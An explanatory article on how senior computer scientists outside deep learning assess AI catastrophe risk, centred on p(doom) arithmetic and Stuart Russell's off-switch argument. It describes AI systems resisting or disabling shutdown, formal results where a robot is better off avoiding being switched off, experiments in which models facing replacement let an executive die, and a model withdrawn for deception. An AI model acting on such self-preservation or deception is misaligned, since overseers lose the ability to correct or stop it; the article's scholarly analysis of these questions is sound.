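# How senior computer scientists outside deep learning judge the risk of AI catastrophe

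## Who these scientists are and what an estimate of catastrophe claims

The risk of AI catastrophe is the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) causes a civilization-scale disaster, up to and including human extinction. Computer scientists have disagreed about this risk since the 1950s, and publicly since 2023. The best-known participants are deep learning researchers, who built many-layered neural networks trained on large amounts of data and expected the most from them. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honor, for that work. Hinton and Bengio now warn of extinction, while LeCun thinks the fear is misplaced.

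For decades, only a minority of researchers used deep learning, and many of the field's most eminent people made their names with other methods. Their views on AI catastrophe range from alarm to dismissal, and several have changed their minds since 2023.

### The traditions outside deep learning

The oldest of these traditions is logic and search. Its programs store knowledge as explicit statements and reach conclusions by inference or by exploring sequences of possible moves. Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Peter Norvig, a former director of research at Google, wrote the textbook from which most students have learned this material and much else since 1995. Michael Wooldridge of Oxford studies multi-agent systems, in which many programs negotiate and cooperate. He wrote a standard textbook on them and has presided over the field's main international conference.

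Judea Pearl of UCLA brought probability into AI in the 1980s with Bayesian networks. These are diagrams of which variables depend on which, and a program can use them to update its beliefs as evidence arrives. Pearl later developed a mathematics of cause and effect, and won the 2011 Turing Award. The neighboring field of statistical learning theory studies how much data a method needs and what can be guaranteed about its errors. Its most prominent figure is Michael I. Jordan of Berkeley, who came first in a 2016 ranking of living computer scientists by influence.

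Scott Aaronson of the University of Texas at Austin and Boaz Barak of Harvard are theorists of computation, who study which problems any machine could solve with limited time and memory. Aaronson is an authority on what quantum computers can and cannot do, and Barak co-wrote a leading graduate textbook on computational complexity. Rodney Brooks, whose work is more practical, founded behavior-based robotics at MIT in the 1980s. Its robots react directly to their sensors without consulting a detailed internal model of the world. He later ran MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner.

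The last group comes from cognitive science. Douglas Hofstadter of Indiana University won a Pulitzer Prize for *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a book about how minds could arise from mechanical rules. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute was his doctoral student and wrote a well-known program that makes analogies. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, began by studying how children learn language. In 2023 he testified on AI to a US Senate subcommittee alongside Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

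The eleven scientists are outside deep learning to varying degrees. Jordan designed an early neural network in 1986, Aaronson spent two years on leave at OpenAI, and Barak joined the company in 2024. But none of the eleven owes their reputation to the methods behind today's AI systems.

### The events in question

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks, though definitions and predicted arrival dates vary. Superintelligence means a system far better than people at nearly all such tasks. BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* describes it as one step beyond AGI.

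AI can cause harm in two main ways, misalignment and misuse. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues something other than what people want. People can also deliberately use an AI system to do harm, for instance to design a biological weapon, and this kind of misuse does not require AGI.

Extinction means that everyone dies. An existential catastrophe is any outcome in which humanity permanently loses its future or control over it, whether or not anyone survives. The word "catastrophe" alone means a very large loss of life or a social collapse from which recovery is possible. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne distinguish three outcomes short of extinction: near-extinction, loss of autonomy (people can no longer make meaningful choices) and mere loss of control (AI systems hold political power but leave people a good deal of freedom in private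 life). They count extinction and the first two as existential, but not mere loss of control, which the broader definition above would include if it were permanent. They also note that doom is less probable when it is defined more strictly.

### Splitting the estimate

The shorthand p(doom) stands for a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. People usually give it as a single figure, which hides where they disagree. It helps to fix a date T and split the figure in two:

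P(catastrophe) = P(AGI by T) × P(catastrophe given AGI) + P(no AGI by T) × P(catastrophe given no AGI)

Here "catastrophe" means a disaster of whatever severity is being discussed, caused by AI and happening by T. The word must have the same meaning in every term of the formula. The formula is elementary probability, so accepting it doesn't require any view about AI.

How much doubt about AGI lowers an estimate of catastrophe depends on how likely catastrophe is without AGI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone puts the chance of AGI by 2050 at 60%, the chance of catastrophe given AGI at 10%, and the chance without AGI at 1%. The total chance of catastrophe is 6.4%. A skeptic who cuts the chance of AGI to 10% and changes nothing else gets 1.9%. If the skeptic also thinks that unreliable systems in careless hands are dangerous in their own right, and so puts the chance of catastrophe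 without AGI at 5%, the total is 5.5%.

Most arguments in this debate each bear on a single term of the formula. Doubts about whether large language models (LLMs, neural networks trained to predict text) can lead to general intelligence lower P(AGI by T), at least for near dates. Experts have ruled out breakthroughs that later happened, which is a reason not to set that term near zero but doesn't show what its value should be. Arguments about machines with badly chosen objectives raise P(catastrophe given AGI), and confidence in engineering or institutions lowers it. Worries about misuse and reliance on faulty systems keep P(catastrophe given no AGI) above zero. Much of what people say about present harms, such as bias or lost jobs, concerns events too small to count as catastrophes, so it doesn't affect the formula.

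The definition of AGI matters less to the total than one might expect. With a stricter definition, some disasters move from the first product to the second, and the sum stays where it was. Cappelen and colleagues take this to its limit. Their hinge is "extremely powerful" AI, by which they mean AI with the capabilities needed to threaten humanity's survival, so their second product is zero by construction. They then split the first product into four safeguards, each of which must fail:

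1. Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming that powerful.
2. Humanity bans the research.
3. The systems' goals keep them from destroying humanity.
4. People reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

Someone who gives each safeguard a 50% chance of working, given that the earlier ones failed, gets a p(doom) of 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. At 90% each the answer is one in ten thousand, and at 10% each it is about 66%. So two people can differ ninefold about each safeguard and end up 6,561-fold apart. The philosophers conclude that a p(doom) of at least 5% is hard to avoid. If the first two safeguards together have at most an 80% chance of holding, then the last two must have at least a 75% chance between them to keep the total below 5%. The arithmetic is sound, but the inputs are judgments, and a person who thinks scientific barriers very likely to hold for a long time will not feel the pressure.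 (Their own time frame is a few thousand years, which makes that a harder position to defend than it would be for 2050.)

### Numbers, signatures, rankings and refusals

Few senior scientists state all the terms. Some give only a number. In the podcast debate *Gary Marcus vs. Liron Shapira*, the two argued over whether p(doom) is about 50% or below 1%. Others rank their worries, putting misinformation or surveillance ahead of extinction, but someone who ranks extinction fifth may still think it has a 5% chance. Others decline to give a number, which is different from giving zero. Some people combine these approaches. LeCun calls any figure a wild guess but, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, considers doom "a lot less likely" than a nuclear holocaust.

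The remaining form is a signature, and most signatures are on two public statements. The first is the *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released on May 30, 2023. The statement is one sentence long, and its signatories agree that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority," alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

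Russell, Norvig and Aaronson signed, as did people from nearly every tradition described above: Robert Kowalski, a founder of logic programming; Alan Mackworth and Bart Selman, known for work on constraints and search; the logician Moshe Vardi; and Ronald Arkin, who wrote a textbook on behavior-based robotics. Wooldridge, Pearl, Jordan, Barak, Brooks, Marcus, Mitchell and Hofstadter are not among the many hundreds of names that the center's page displays at first. This is weak evidence that they did not sign, because the rest of the list is behind a button. If they did not sign, they may have been indifferent to petitions.

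Signing the statement commits a person to little. Its single sentence gives no probability or date and doesn't specify whether the danger comes from misuse or misalignment. Altman and Dario Amodei, who run two of the companies building the technology, signed it, and so did Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants them stopped. Someone with a p(doom) of 1% could honestly sign it, since a 1% chance of everyone dying still means a great many expected deaths.

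The second statement, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, goes further. Published on October 22, 2025, it calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once there is broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. AFP counted more than 700 signatories on the first day (*Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest*, 2025). The statement's page has since shown 71,390, and the institute's index of open letters shows 134,015.

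Russell signed this statement too. In the institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), he describes it as a demand for adequate safety measures on a technology whose own developers see a significant chance of extinction, and denies that it is a ban "in the usual sense." The announcement mentions none of the other ten, but it highlights only a few dozen well-known supporters, so it is unclear where Norvig, Aaronson, Marcus and the rest stand on the statement.

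The statement concerns systems that outperform all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks," whereas Hardin writes "most cognitive tasks," a lower bar. SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025) turned the statement into a call to halt AGI. That is a different proposal. In the formula, a halt to AGI would lower P(AGI by T), while a prohibition that begins only above the human level would leave that term unchanged and lower P(catastrophe given AGI).

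### The quarrel of September 2026

In September 2026, discussion of p(doom) spread beyond specialists. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, with a post accusing the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives." The post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly backed him and gave his own p(doom) estimate, which journalists then compared with those of other well-known people. Axios collected most of the positions below. Coxon's words come from a BBC report quoted in LaBossiere's *Will AI Kill Us All?* (2026).

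| Speaker | Event | By when | On what condition | How likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | within a decade | none stated | over 10% |
| Coxon | "we could all die" | "the immediate future" | progress does not slow | "a strong chance" |
| Hinton | human extinction | none stated | none stated | 10–20% |
| Amodei | things go "really, really badly" | none stated | none stated | 25% |
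| Paul Christiano, OpenAI board member | permanent loss of control, after which most people could die | none stated | superintelligence without more robust alignment | expects it; no figure |

Amodei may be no more worried than Hubinger, even though the last column lists 25% for him and 10% for Hubinger. Things can go really badly in many ways that leave people alive, so the two men could agree on every detail and still report different figures. Christiano's estimate is conditional. To compare it with the others, one would have to multiply it by the chance that someone builds superintelligence in that way, which he does not give. The event he describes also counts as doom under the broad definition of existential catastrophe, but may not under the definition Cappelen and colleagues use.

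Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, also changes the deadline, quoting Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly but restating it a few lines later as "by 2030." This makes the claim far stronger, because a 10% risk spread evenly over ten years comes to less than 5% by the end of 2030, and probably even less if the danger grows with the systems' abilities. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, described the event more loosely, as "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)." Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asked what would be similarly bad. Permanent subjugation is one possible answer, but readers cannot know from the phrase which outcomes Marks had in mind. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) avoids this problem in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* by stating at the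 start that he means extinction, and specifically extinction by AI.

Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports that Hinton told the BBC his 10% figure was "not unreasonable" and that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. Harford himself objects that a forecast needs a measurable event and a deadline, and that waiting for the deadline is a poor way to test a forecast of human extinction. He points to a project involving the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, in which AI forecasters estimate the chances of AI-caused disasters smaller than extinction, of increasing size and starting at a thousand deaths. They put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050.

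We can compare those figures with Hubinger's, although the events differ. If AI kills everyone by 2036, it will also have killed a billion people by 2050, so the chance of the first cannot exceed the chance of the second. Hubinger puts the first above 10% and the forecasters put the second below 5%, so at least one of those estimates is wrong.

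## Stuart Russell's argument that machines with fixed objectives are dangerous

Of the eleven scientists, Stuart Russell has made the most detailed case for alarm. In the first edition of their textbook (1995), he and Norvig asked what would happen if AI research succeeded. He began to work on the question seriously during a sabbatical in Paris between 2012 and 2014, and answered it for general readers in *Human Compatible* (2019). The textbook's fourth edition (2021) has a shorter version of his answer. His argument is about how engineers design machines and doesn't require a machine to be conscious or to hate anyone.

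### The premises

Russell's argument starts from what he calls the standard model of AI, in which a person specifies an objective, such as winning a chess game or reaching the airport, and the machine computes actions that achieve it. Neighboring fields work the same way, according to the textbook. Control engineers minimize a cost function and statisticians minimize a loss function, and in each case a person outside the system supplies the function.

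The standard model worked well in laboratories, and Russell explained why in an October 2026 interview, which InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026) summarizes in Ukrainian. If a robot can only move around a laboratory, and its commands are to go to the elevator, display a greeting for a visitor and bring the visitor back, people can foresee most of the possible consequences of its actions. They can no longer do so when a machine can do a great many things in the outside world.

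Russell calls one danger of fixed objectives the King Midas problem. Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and it did, including his food, drink and family. His wish was clear, but it left out nearly everything else he cared about. Russell thinks any written objective for a powerful machine will have the same defect. In Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), he argues that nobody can list and correctly weight every goal, exception and caveat, or even know what the right ones are.

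If an objective includes one quantity and omits another, a machine optimizing it will sacrifice any amount of the second for the smallest gain in the first. *Human Compatible* gives the example of a system told to reverse the acidification of the oceans. It finds a fast chemical reaction that works but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. A weaker system with the same instructions would never have found the reaction. So a flawed objective can be harmless for years and become dangerous only when the machine improves.

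People could still correct the mistake if they could switch the machine off, but Russell's third premise is that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to stop them. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee will fail if someone switches it off on the way, so a plan that includes disabling the switch is more likely to succeed than the same plan without that step. As Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had made the general point in 2008. LeCun, among others, has replied that a machine will not resist unless someone programs it to preserve itself. The coffee example counters this reply, because the robot has a reason to resist even though nobody gave it a survival drive. But the example shows only that the incentive exists. A machine may never act on it if it cannot represent its own off switch, or if disabling the switch would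 hinder its goal more than help.

The last premise, which Russell calls the gorilla problem, concerns power. He was still using the phrase in December 2025, on The Diary Of CEO's *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI*. The ancestors of gorillas also gave rise to humans, and gorillas now survive only if people let them. People are weaker than gorillas and mostly bear them no ill will, but gained this power over them by being more intelligent. In *Human Compatible*, Russell asks whether people could keep control of machines more intelligent than themselves.

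The gorilla comparison is limited evidence, because gorillas did not design humans and had no say in what humans would want. Russell accepts this difference and bases his remedy on it. The gorilla problem explains why losing control would matter so much, but the case for expecting to lose it depends on the other premises and on the idea that a machine doesn't acquire good goals merely by becoming more intelligent. Aaronson, for one, doubts that idea. The argument also doesn't predict when humans might lose control. For timing, Russell relies on an analogy with nuclear physics, where a breakthrough came almost as soon as an expert had dismissed the possibility.

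### The assistance game

In *Human Compatible*, Russell proposes replacing the standard model with three principles. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and it learns about them from what people do. He calls the resulting mathematical problem an assistance game, with a human and a machine as players. Both receive the same payoff, which is the outcome's value to the human, but the machine is not given the formula for calculating it. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, Russell predicts that uncertainty about human preferences would make machines "more robust, controllable, and deferential."

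The simplest assistance game is about the off switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that has identified a possible action and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the person in charge. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer by announcing the action and waiting for the person to allow it or press the switch.

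Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The person knows which. The robot's options then have these expected values:

- Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- Switching itself off: 0
- Deferring: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is best because the person allows the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad. With these odds, though, the robot would not have acted on its own, so the person mainly helps by letting it do something useful. The safety benefit is clearer if the chance of a good outcome rises to 0.8. Acting at once is then worth 4, so a robot that simply maximized its best estimate would go ahead. Deferring is worth 8, because the person blocks the action in the one case in five where its value would be −20.

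The result holds for any beliefs the robot might have. Write U for the value of the action to the person, and E for the average over the robot's beliefs. If the person knows U and chooses accordingly, then

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the value of deferring, and the right side is the value of the better of the other two options. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0, so its average is at least as large as both E[U] and 0. Deferring is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. The same reasoning shows that free information never hurts a decision-maker who uses it well, and here the information is the person's choice.

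The argument depends on the robot treating a human's decision to switch it off as evidence of what the human wants. If lightning sometimes cut the power at random, the robot would learn nothing from the outages and would have a reason to install a lightning rod. Earlier work by Nate Soares and colleagues (2015) had tried to make machines indifferent to being switched off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead give the robot a positive reason to leave the switch alone, which follows from its goal of being useful.

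### When the robot stops deferring

The inequality assumes that the person never makes a mistake, but real people do. We can calculate how much this matters by keeping the payoffs of +10 and −20 and assuming that the person makes the wrong choice the same fraction of the time whichever payoff is the true one.

| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to someone who never errs | Error rate above which deferring no longer pays |
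|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A robot that is 80% sure will defer to a person who is wrong a third of the time. At 99%, it stops deferring to anyone who is wrong more than about one time in fifty, and a robot that is completely certain has no reason to defer to anyone who can make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the last point in general, but they do not consider it a flaw in every case. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch, because the car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler does not.

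They also study a more realistic kind of error, in which people choose badly mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to defer is

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C)

π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, and π′ is how steeply that probability rises as the action gets better. C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is unsure and the person's choices reflect what is good for them. The second term is what the robot would lose if the switch went off just as often but at random. The robot defers only when the first term is larger.

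Making the robot very uncertain about what people want would make it more deferential but less helpful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. The loss from adding more uncertainty grew with the number of actions the robot could choose from, which is discouraging because a general-purpose machine has a great many. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) summarizes the earlier paper's result as a fine balance, in which a robot that is too certain what people want, and knows them to be irrational, has less reason to let them switch it off, while one that is too uncertain defers so readily that it is of little use.

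More recent work has narrowed the guarantee. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) treats the person's behavior as a signal from which the robot estimates what the person wants, much as a machine learning system would. If the person is boundedly rational, a robot without uncertainty will disable its off switch. Uncertainty is therefore necessary for deference in this model, but it may not be enough to ensure it.

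In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), Garber and colleagues, again including Russell, drop the assumption that the person knows everything the robot knows. They find that a robot should then sometimes avoid being switched off, even if the person it works for is perfectly rational. Suppose the robot has checked that a risky-looking action is safe but can't show the person its evidence. The person would sensibly switch it off, so a robot trying to help would have good reason not to give them the chance. A machine much more capable than people would often be in this position.

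Russell should worry most about a robot with the wrong model. Ryan Carey showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that a programmer's error in describing possible human preferences to the robot can remove its reason to obey a shutdown command. If the description leaves out what people really want, the robot can't learn it, however long it watches them. It will grow confident in the wrong answer that best fits what it sees, and treat people's protests as human error. Designers therefore still face a version of the King Midas problem. They no longer have to write down the right objective, but they must write down a set of possibilities that includes it, along with a sound account of how human behavior reveals human wishes. That task is easier, but how much easier is an open question.

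Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another limit, which is that the robot in their game can learn about U only from the person's decision. If it had other sources, it might disable the switch, study the matter on its own and then decide. So the theorem gives a robot reason to defer only as long as it believes it can learn something from the person that it could not learn more easily elsewhere.

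### Would an intelligent machine know what we meant?

Melanie Mitchell disputed an earlier step in the argument in a *New York Times* essay published soon after *Human Compatible*. Russell had imagined a superintelligent climate-control system that restores carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels by getting rid of the human population. Mitchell found this incoherent. She argued that a machine able to outwit all of humanity would need to understand people deeply, and would therefore realize that nobody asking for a better climate wanted to die for it. In her view, common sense about human purposes is part of general intelligence, and a system without it would be too limited to take over.

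Russell replies that understanding a wish is different from acting to fulfill it. A swindler may understand his victim's hopes better than the victim's friends do, and use that understanding to cheat him. Likewise, a machine built on the standard model could predict exactly how appalled people would be by its plan. This would help it anticipate their resistance, but would not change the objective it was maximizing.

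Russell is right as a point of logic, because nothing in the definition of an optimizer makes it adopt the goals it can model. Mitchell's objection is stronger as a claim about the machines people will actually build. If engineers make machines intelligent by training them on human language and judgments, the machines may acquire human concerns along with human knowledge. It might then be very hard, even for someone trying, to build a highly intelligent machine that follows its objective literally. Whether that is so depends on the training, so resolving the dispute requires evidence about how real systems behave.

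### Does the argument fit language models?

Russell developed his argument before large language models became the leading approach to AI, and they fit the standard model badly. Nobody gives a language model an explicit goal for the world. Its developers first train it to predict text, then adjust it with rewards for answers that people prefer or that pass automatic checks. The training procedure has fixed objectives, but if the finished network consistently pursues any goals, they are a by-product of training that no one specified and no one can yet reliably identify.

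Current models rarely fail by taking a request too literally, which weakens the King Midas problem in its original form. A user who asked one how to de-acidify the oceans would not have to mention that people need oxygen. On this point, Mitchell's expectation has held up better than the examples in *Human Compatible*.

Under the standard model, an engineer can at least inspect the objective for mistakes, but a language model's objective is unknown. In an interview with Forster (2026), *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*, Russell calls these systems "human imitators" to explain why they will replace workers. Since 2023 he has also argued that imitation may pass on goals. People write to persuade, to sell, to win arguments and to keep their jobs, and a system that learns to write as they do may learn to pursue those goals for itself. This is plausible, though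 a system can also reproduce ambitious language without having any ambitions.

Some evidence supports Russell's distinction between understanding and motivation. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra because tests showed that it was deceptive and misaligned in other ways, according to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. A system needs some grasp of what people expect in order to deceive them, so the model's problem was not a lack of common sense about its users.

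In a deposition of December 2, 2025, quoted in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, Russell said there was "qualitative evidence" that AI systems would let people die to avoid a shutdown. The article suggests he had in mind Anthropic's experiments with a made-up scenario, in which models acting as office assistants faced replacement and some let an executive suffocate. Anthropic's researchers had designed the scenario so that the model had few other ways to keep its position. The experiments show that language models can behave as Russell predicted without anyone programming a survival drive. They don't show how often models would do this in ordinary use, or whether the models were pursuing a goal or imitating familiar stories about threatened machines.

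Russell's remedy is also hard to apply to language models. The off-switch theorem applies to a robot that is designed to maximize a person's utility and has well-defined probabilities about what that utility is. No one has shown that a language model's uncertainty has this structure, even if the model asks clarifying questions when a request is vague, so the theorem guarantees nothing about it. Russell seems to agree. In a December 2025 interview with Whitworth, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, he said he thinks a machine can be both superintelligent and safe, by "a long, narrow, difficult technology path" that the industry is not following. Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, see no such path. Russell also told Whitworth he doubts language models will lead to AGI, though he expects AGI to arrive eventually by some route.

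### How much risk is acceptable

Russell does not seem to have published a p(doom). In the deposition, a lawyer asked him whether there was a scientifically reliable way to put a percentage on the risk of extinction from AGI. He called it the right question but did not give a number. He said that he could not tell where the widely quoted estimates came from, and that producing one was very difficult, partly because nobody understands how the systems work. He is willing to give percentages on other subjects, and told Whitworth that there was a 75% chance that the AI investment bubble would burst.

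What he offers in place of an estimate is a standard. If society accepts one chance in ten million per year of a nuclear meltdown, he told Whitworth, then an acceptable chance of human extinction must be somewhere between one in 100 million and one in a billion. In the deposition he said "closer to 1 in 100 million per year," and compared this with the background risk from asteroids. Against the standard he sets what company leaders say. Whitworth lists 25% for Amodei, 20% for Elon Musk and 10% for Sundar Pichai, the head of Google. (The deposition, as PC Gamer prints it, credits the 25% to the economist Daron Acemoglu, which is probably a slip.)

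Russell concludes that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow." Dividing the leaders' estimates by the standard gives a much larger ratio, since 10% is ten million times one in 100 million, and 25% is 250 million times one in a billion. The likely explanation is that the standard is a yearly rate, while the estimates are totals for an unstated period. A 10% risk spread evenly over a century is about 0.1% a year, which is 100,000 to a million times the standard, as Russell said. However, Whitworth doesn't quote him making this conversion, and spreading the risk over a single decade would make the factor ten times as large.

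The exact ratio hardly affects the argument, because the gap is so wide. Even if the company leaders exaggerate a thousandfold and the true risk over a century is 0.01%, the yearly risk is still a hundred times the laxer end of Russell's standard. Russell therefore doesn't need to give a p(doom) or show that catastrophe is likely. He only has to show that nobody can justify confidence that the yearly risk is as low as one in 100 million, and he is surely right about that.

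But a standard that strict ignores benefits. A technology that cured major diseases could save enough lives to justify some risk, though probably not a risk of 10%. The standard is also far easier to apply to nuclear reactors than to AI. Nuclear engineers calculate tiny probabilities by combining the known failure rates of pumps, valves and backup systems, but nobody has comparable figures for the ways an AI system might end humanity. So for now, a developer could not meet the standard even with a perfectly safe system. Russell would say this is a good reason to wait. A critic could answer that the same rule, applied consistently, would forbid any new technology for which someone could describe a path to extinction.

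### His statements in 2026

At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Russell told Forster that governments were letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth," and called this a dereliction of duty. He described the danger as AI systems taking control, with human civilization as "collateral damage." He said he believed the head of every major AI company wanted to "disarm" but could not do so alone, because investors would remove anyone who tried. Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, compares this standoff to the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War.

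Part of Russell's claim about company leaders rests on private conversations that outsiders can't check. Whitworth reports that an unnamed chief executive told Russell that only a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl would bring regulation, and that such a disaster was the best outcome to hope for. In public, Altman and Amodei signed the 2023 statement on extinction, but neither signed the 2025 call for a prohibition on superintelligence, which would have bound their competitors too. Russell also blames investors for the fact that they didn't sign. He may be right, but an executive who only wanted to win the race would have behaved the same way.

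In May he testified in *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit in which Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its charitable mission. Musk's side paid him $5,000 an hour as an expert witness. OpenAI had tried to keep him from testifying. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court*, the company's filing called him a "prominent AI doomer," although Altman had signed the same extinction warning as Russell. Local News Matters reported that OpenAI's lawyers did not dispute his credentials but argued that his opinions were merely personal views without scientific authority.

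Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let Russell testify but excluded his opinion on how likely a catastrophe was. When Musk's lawyer argued that the ruling barred only numerical estimates, she extended it to any discussion of a catastrophic or extinction event, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). She said the case was about a charitable trust, not the safety of AI.

The judge in Musk's OpenAI case had forbidden Russell to discuss extinction, so its absence from his list of harms is not evidence that he had come to rank present harms above it. SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI’s Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial* reports that he listed discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation and chatbot users who slide into psychosis. He also said that the first company to reach AGI would have a growing advantage over everyone else, and that this winner-take-all contest was itself a threat to humanity.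 eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s ‘Tension’ Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* (2026) points out that his evidence about the tension between safety and the pursuit of AGI did not settle the legal question, and Musk lost the case. A month later Russell told the German press that humanity was losing control of the technology.

Russell's October interview with The Information followed OpenAI's decision to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra, on which he commented, "I think it's about time." According to InternetUA's summary, he first spoke of "value alignment" in 2014 and now regrets the phrase, because people took it to mean building machines that know exactly what humans want and then leaving them to do it. He says that goal is unattainable. This is his old objection to the standard model, and it is why he wants machines that remain uncertain about human preferences and open to correction. The objection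 is consistent with his statement to Whitworth that a safe superintelligence is possible. The interview's headline, which suggests that alignment might be impossible, makes him sound more pessimistic than he is.

In the same interview, Russell criticized a proposal by Anthropic's leadership to slow the pace of AI development. He wants governments to require certification before a model goes on the market, as they do for passenger aircraft. Aircraft certification works because engineers can calculate and test how a wing will fail. Russell has testified that nobody understands language models well enough to do the same for them. A regulator who applied his standard would therefore have to refuse a certificate to any language model that might be powerful enough to threaten human control.

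## The argument from Rutherford and Szilard that breakthroughs cannot be foreseen

Russell's account of misaligned objectives leaves open when machines might become capable enough for the misalignment to matter. He argues that nobody can know the date, so people should prepare without one. His main evidence is an episode from nuclear physics, which he and Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, retold in 2016 in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*.

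### From "moonshine" to the first reactor

Ernest Rutherford discovered the atomic nucleus and knew more about it than almost anyone. On September 11, 1933, he told a scientific meeting in England that people who hoped to draw useful power from atoms were talking "moonshine." The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read about the talk in *The Times* the next day. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*, he thought of the nuclear chain reaction that afternoon on a London street corner.

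Rutherford had been talking about bombarding atoms with accelerated protons. A nucleus repels protons because both carry a positive charge, so an accelerator uses a lot of energy on each proton, and most of them miss. Neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before, have no charge. Szilard saw that if a nucleus struck by one neutron released two, those could strike two more nuclei, and the number of neutrons would double at every step. Eighty doublings would split about half a kilogram of uranium.

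According to the Nuclear Museum, neither Szilard nor anyone else knew which element could sustain a chain reaction. He nevertheless applied for a patent on July 4, 1934. The application already described critical mass, the amount of material needed to keep a chain reaction going, according to Leo Szilard Online's *Invention and Discovery*. His search for a suitable element failed, and in December 1938 he wrote a letter giving up the patent. That same month, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that neutrons split uranium. An editorial note in Szilard's *Reminiscences* records that he withdrew the letter by telegram on January 26, 1939. The first reactor ran in Chicago on December 2, 1942, a little over nine years after Szilard had the idea.

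The timing of Szilard's idea is less certain than in the usual telling. Dafoe and Russell write that it came "less than 24 hours" after Rutherford's speech. Szilard himself said decades later only that it came in the fall of 1933, and the blog post *what was done in physics today* (2014) puts it on September 13.

What Rutherford meant is also disputed. In one version of his remarks from the time, he dismissed only what physicists could do "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge." *Nature* reported a more absolute dismissal. The historian John Jenkin has questioned whether Rutherford believed what he said in public, and Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* says he feared that people might release the energy of the nucleus before they had learned to live in peace.

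If Rutherford meant the careful version, he was right, since nobody has built a power station that works by firing protons at atoms. The episode then supports a subtler lesson than the usual one, that an expert can judge every known method correctly and still be overtaken by an unknown one. Szilard's letter of December 1938 may be the better example for Russell's purpose, because Szilard had believed in the chain reaction longer than anyone and gave up on it in the same month that others discovered fission.

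### What follows from the episode

Russell's argument has three premises:

1. Experts have dismissed a breakthrough on the eve of it, so their doubts are weak evidence that none is coming.
2. AGI may need only a few more ideas, and an idea can come at any time.
3. Making such a system safe will take a long time, and nobody can say in advance how long.

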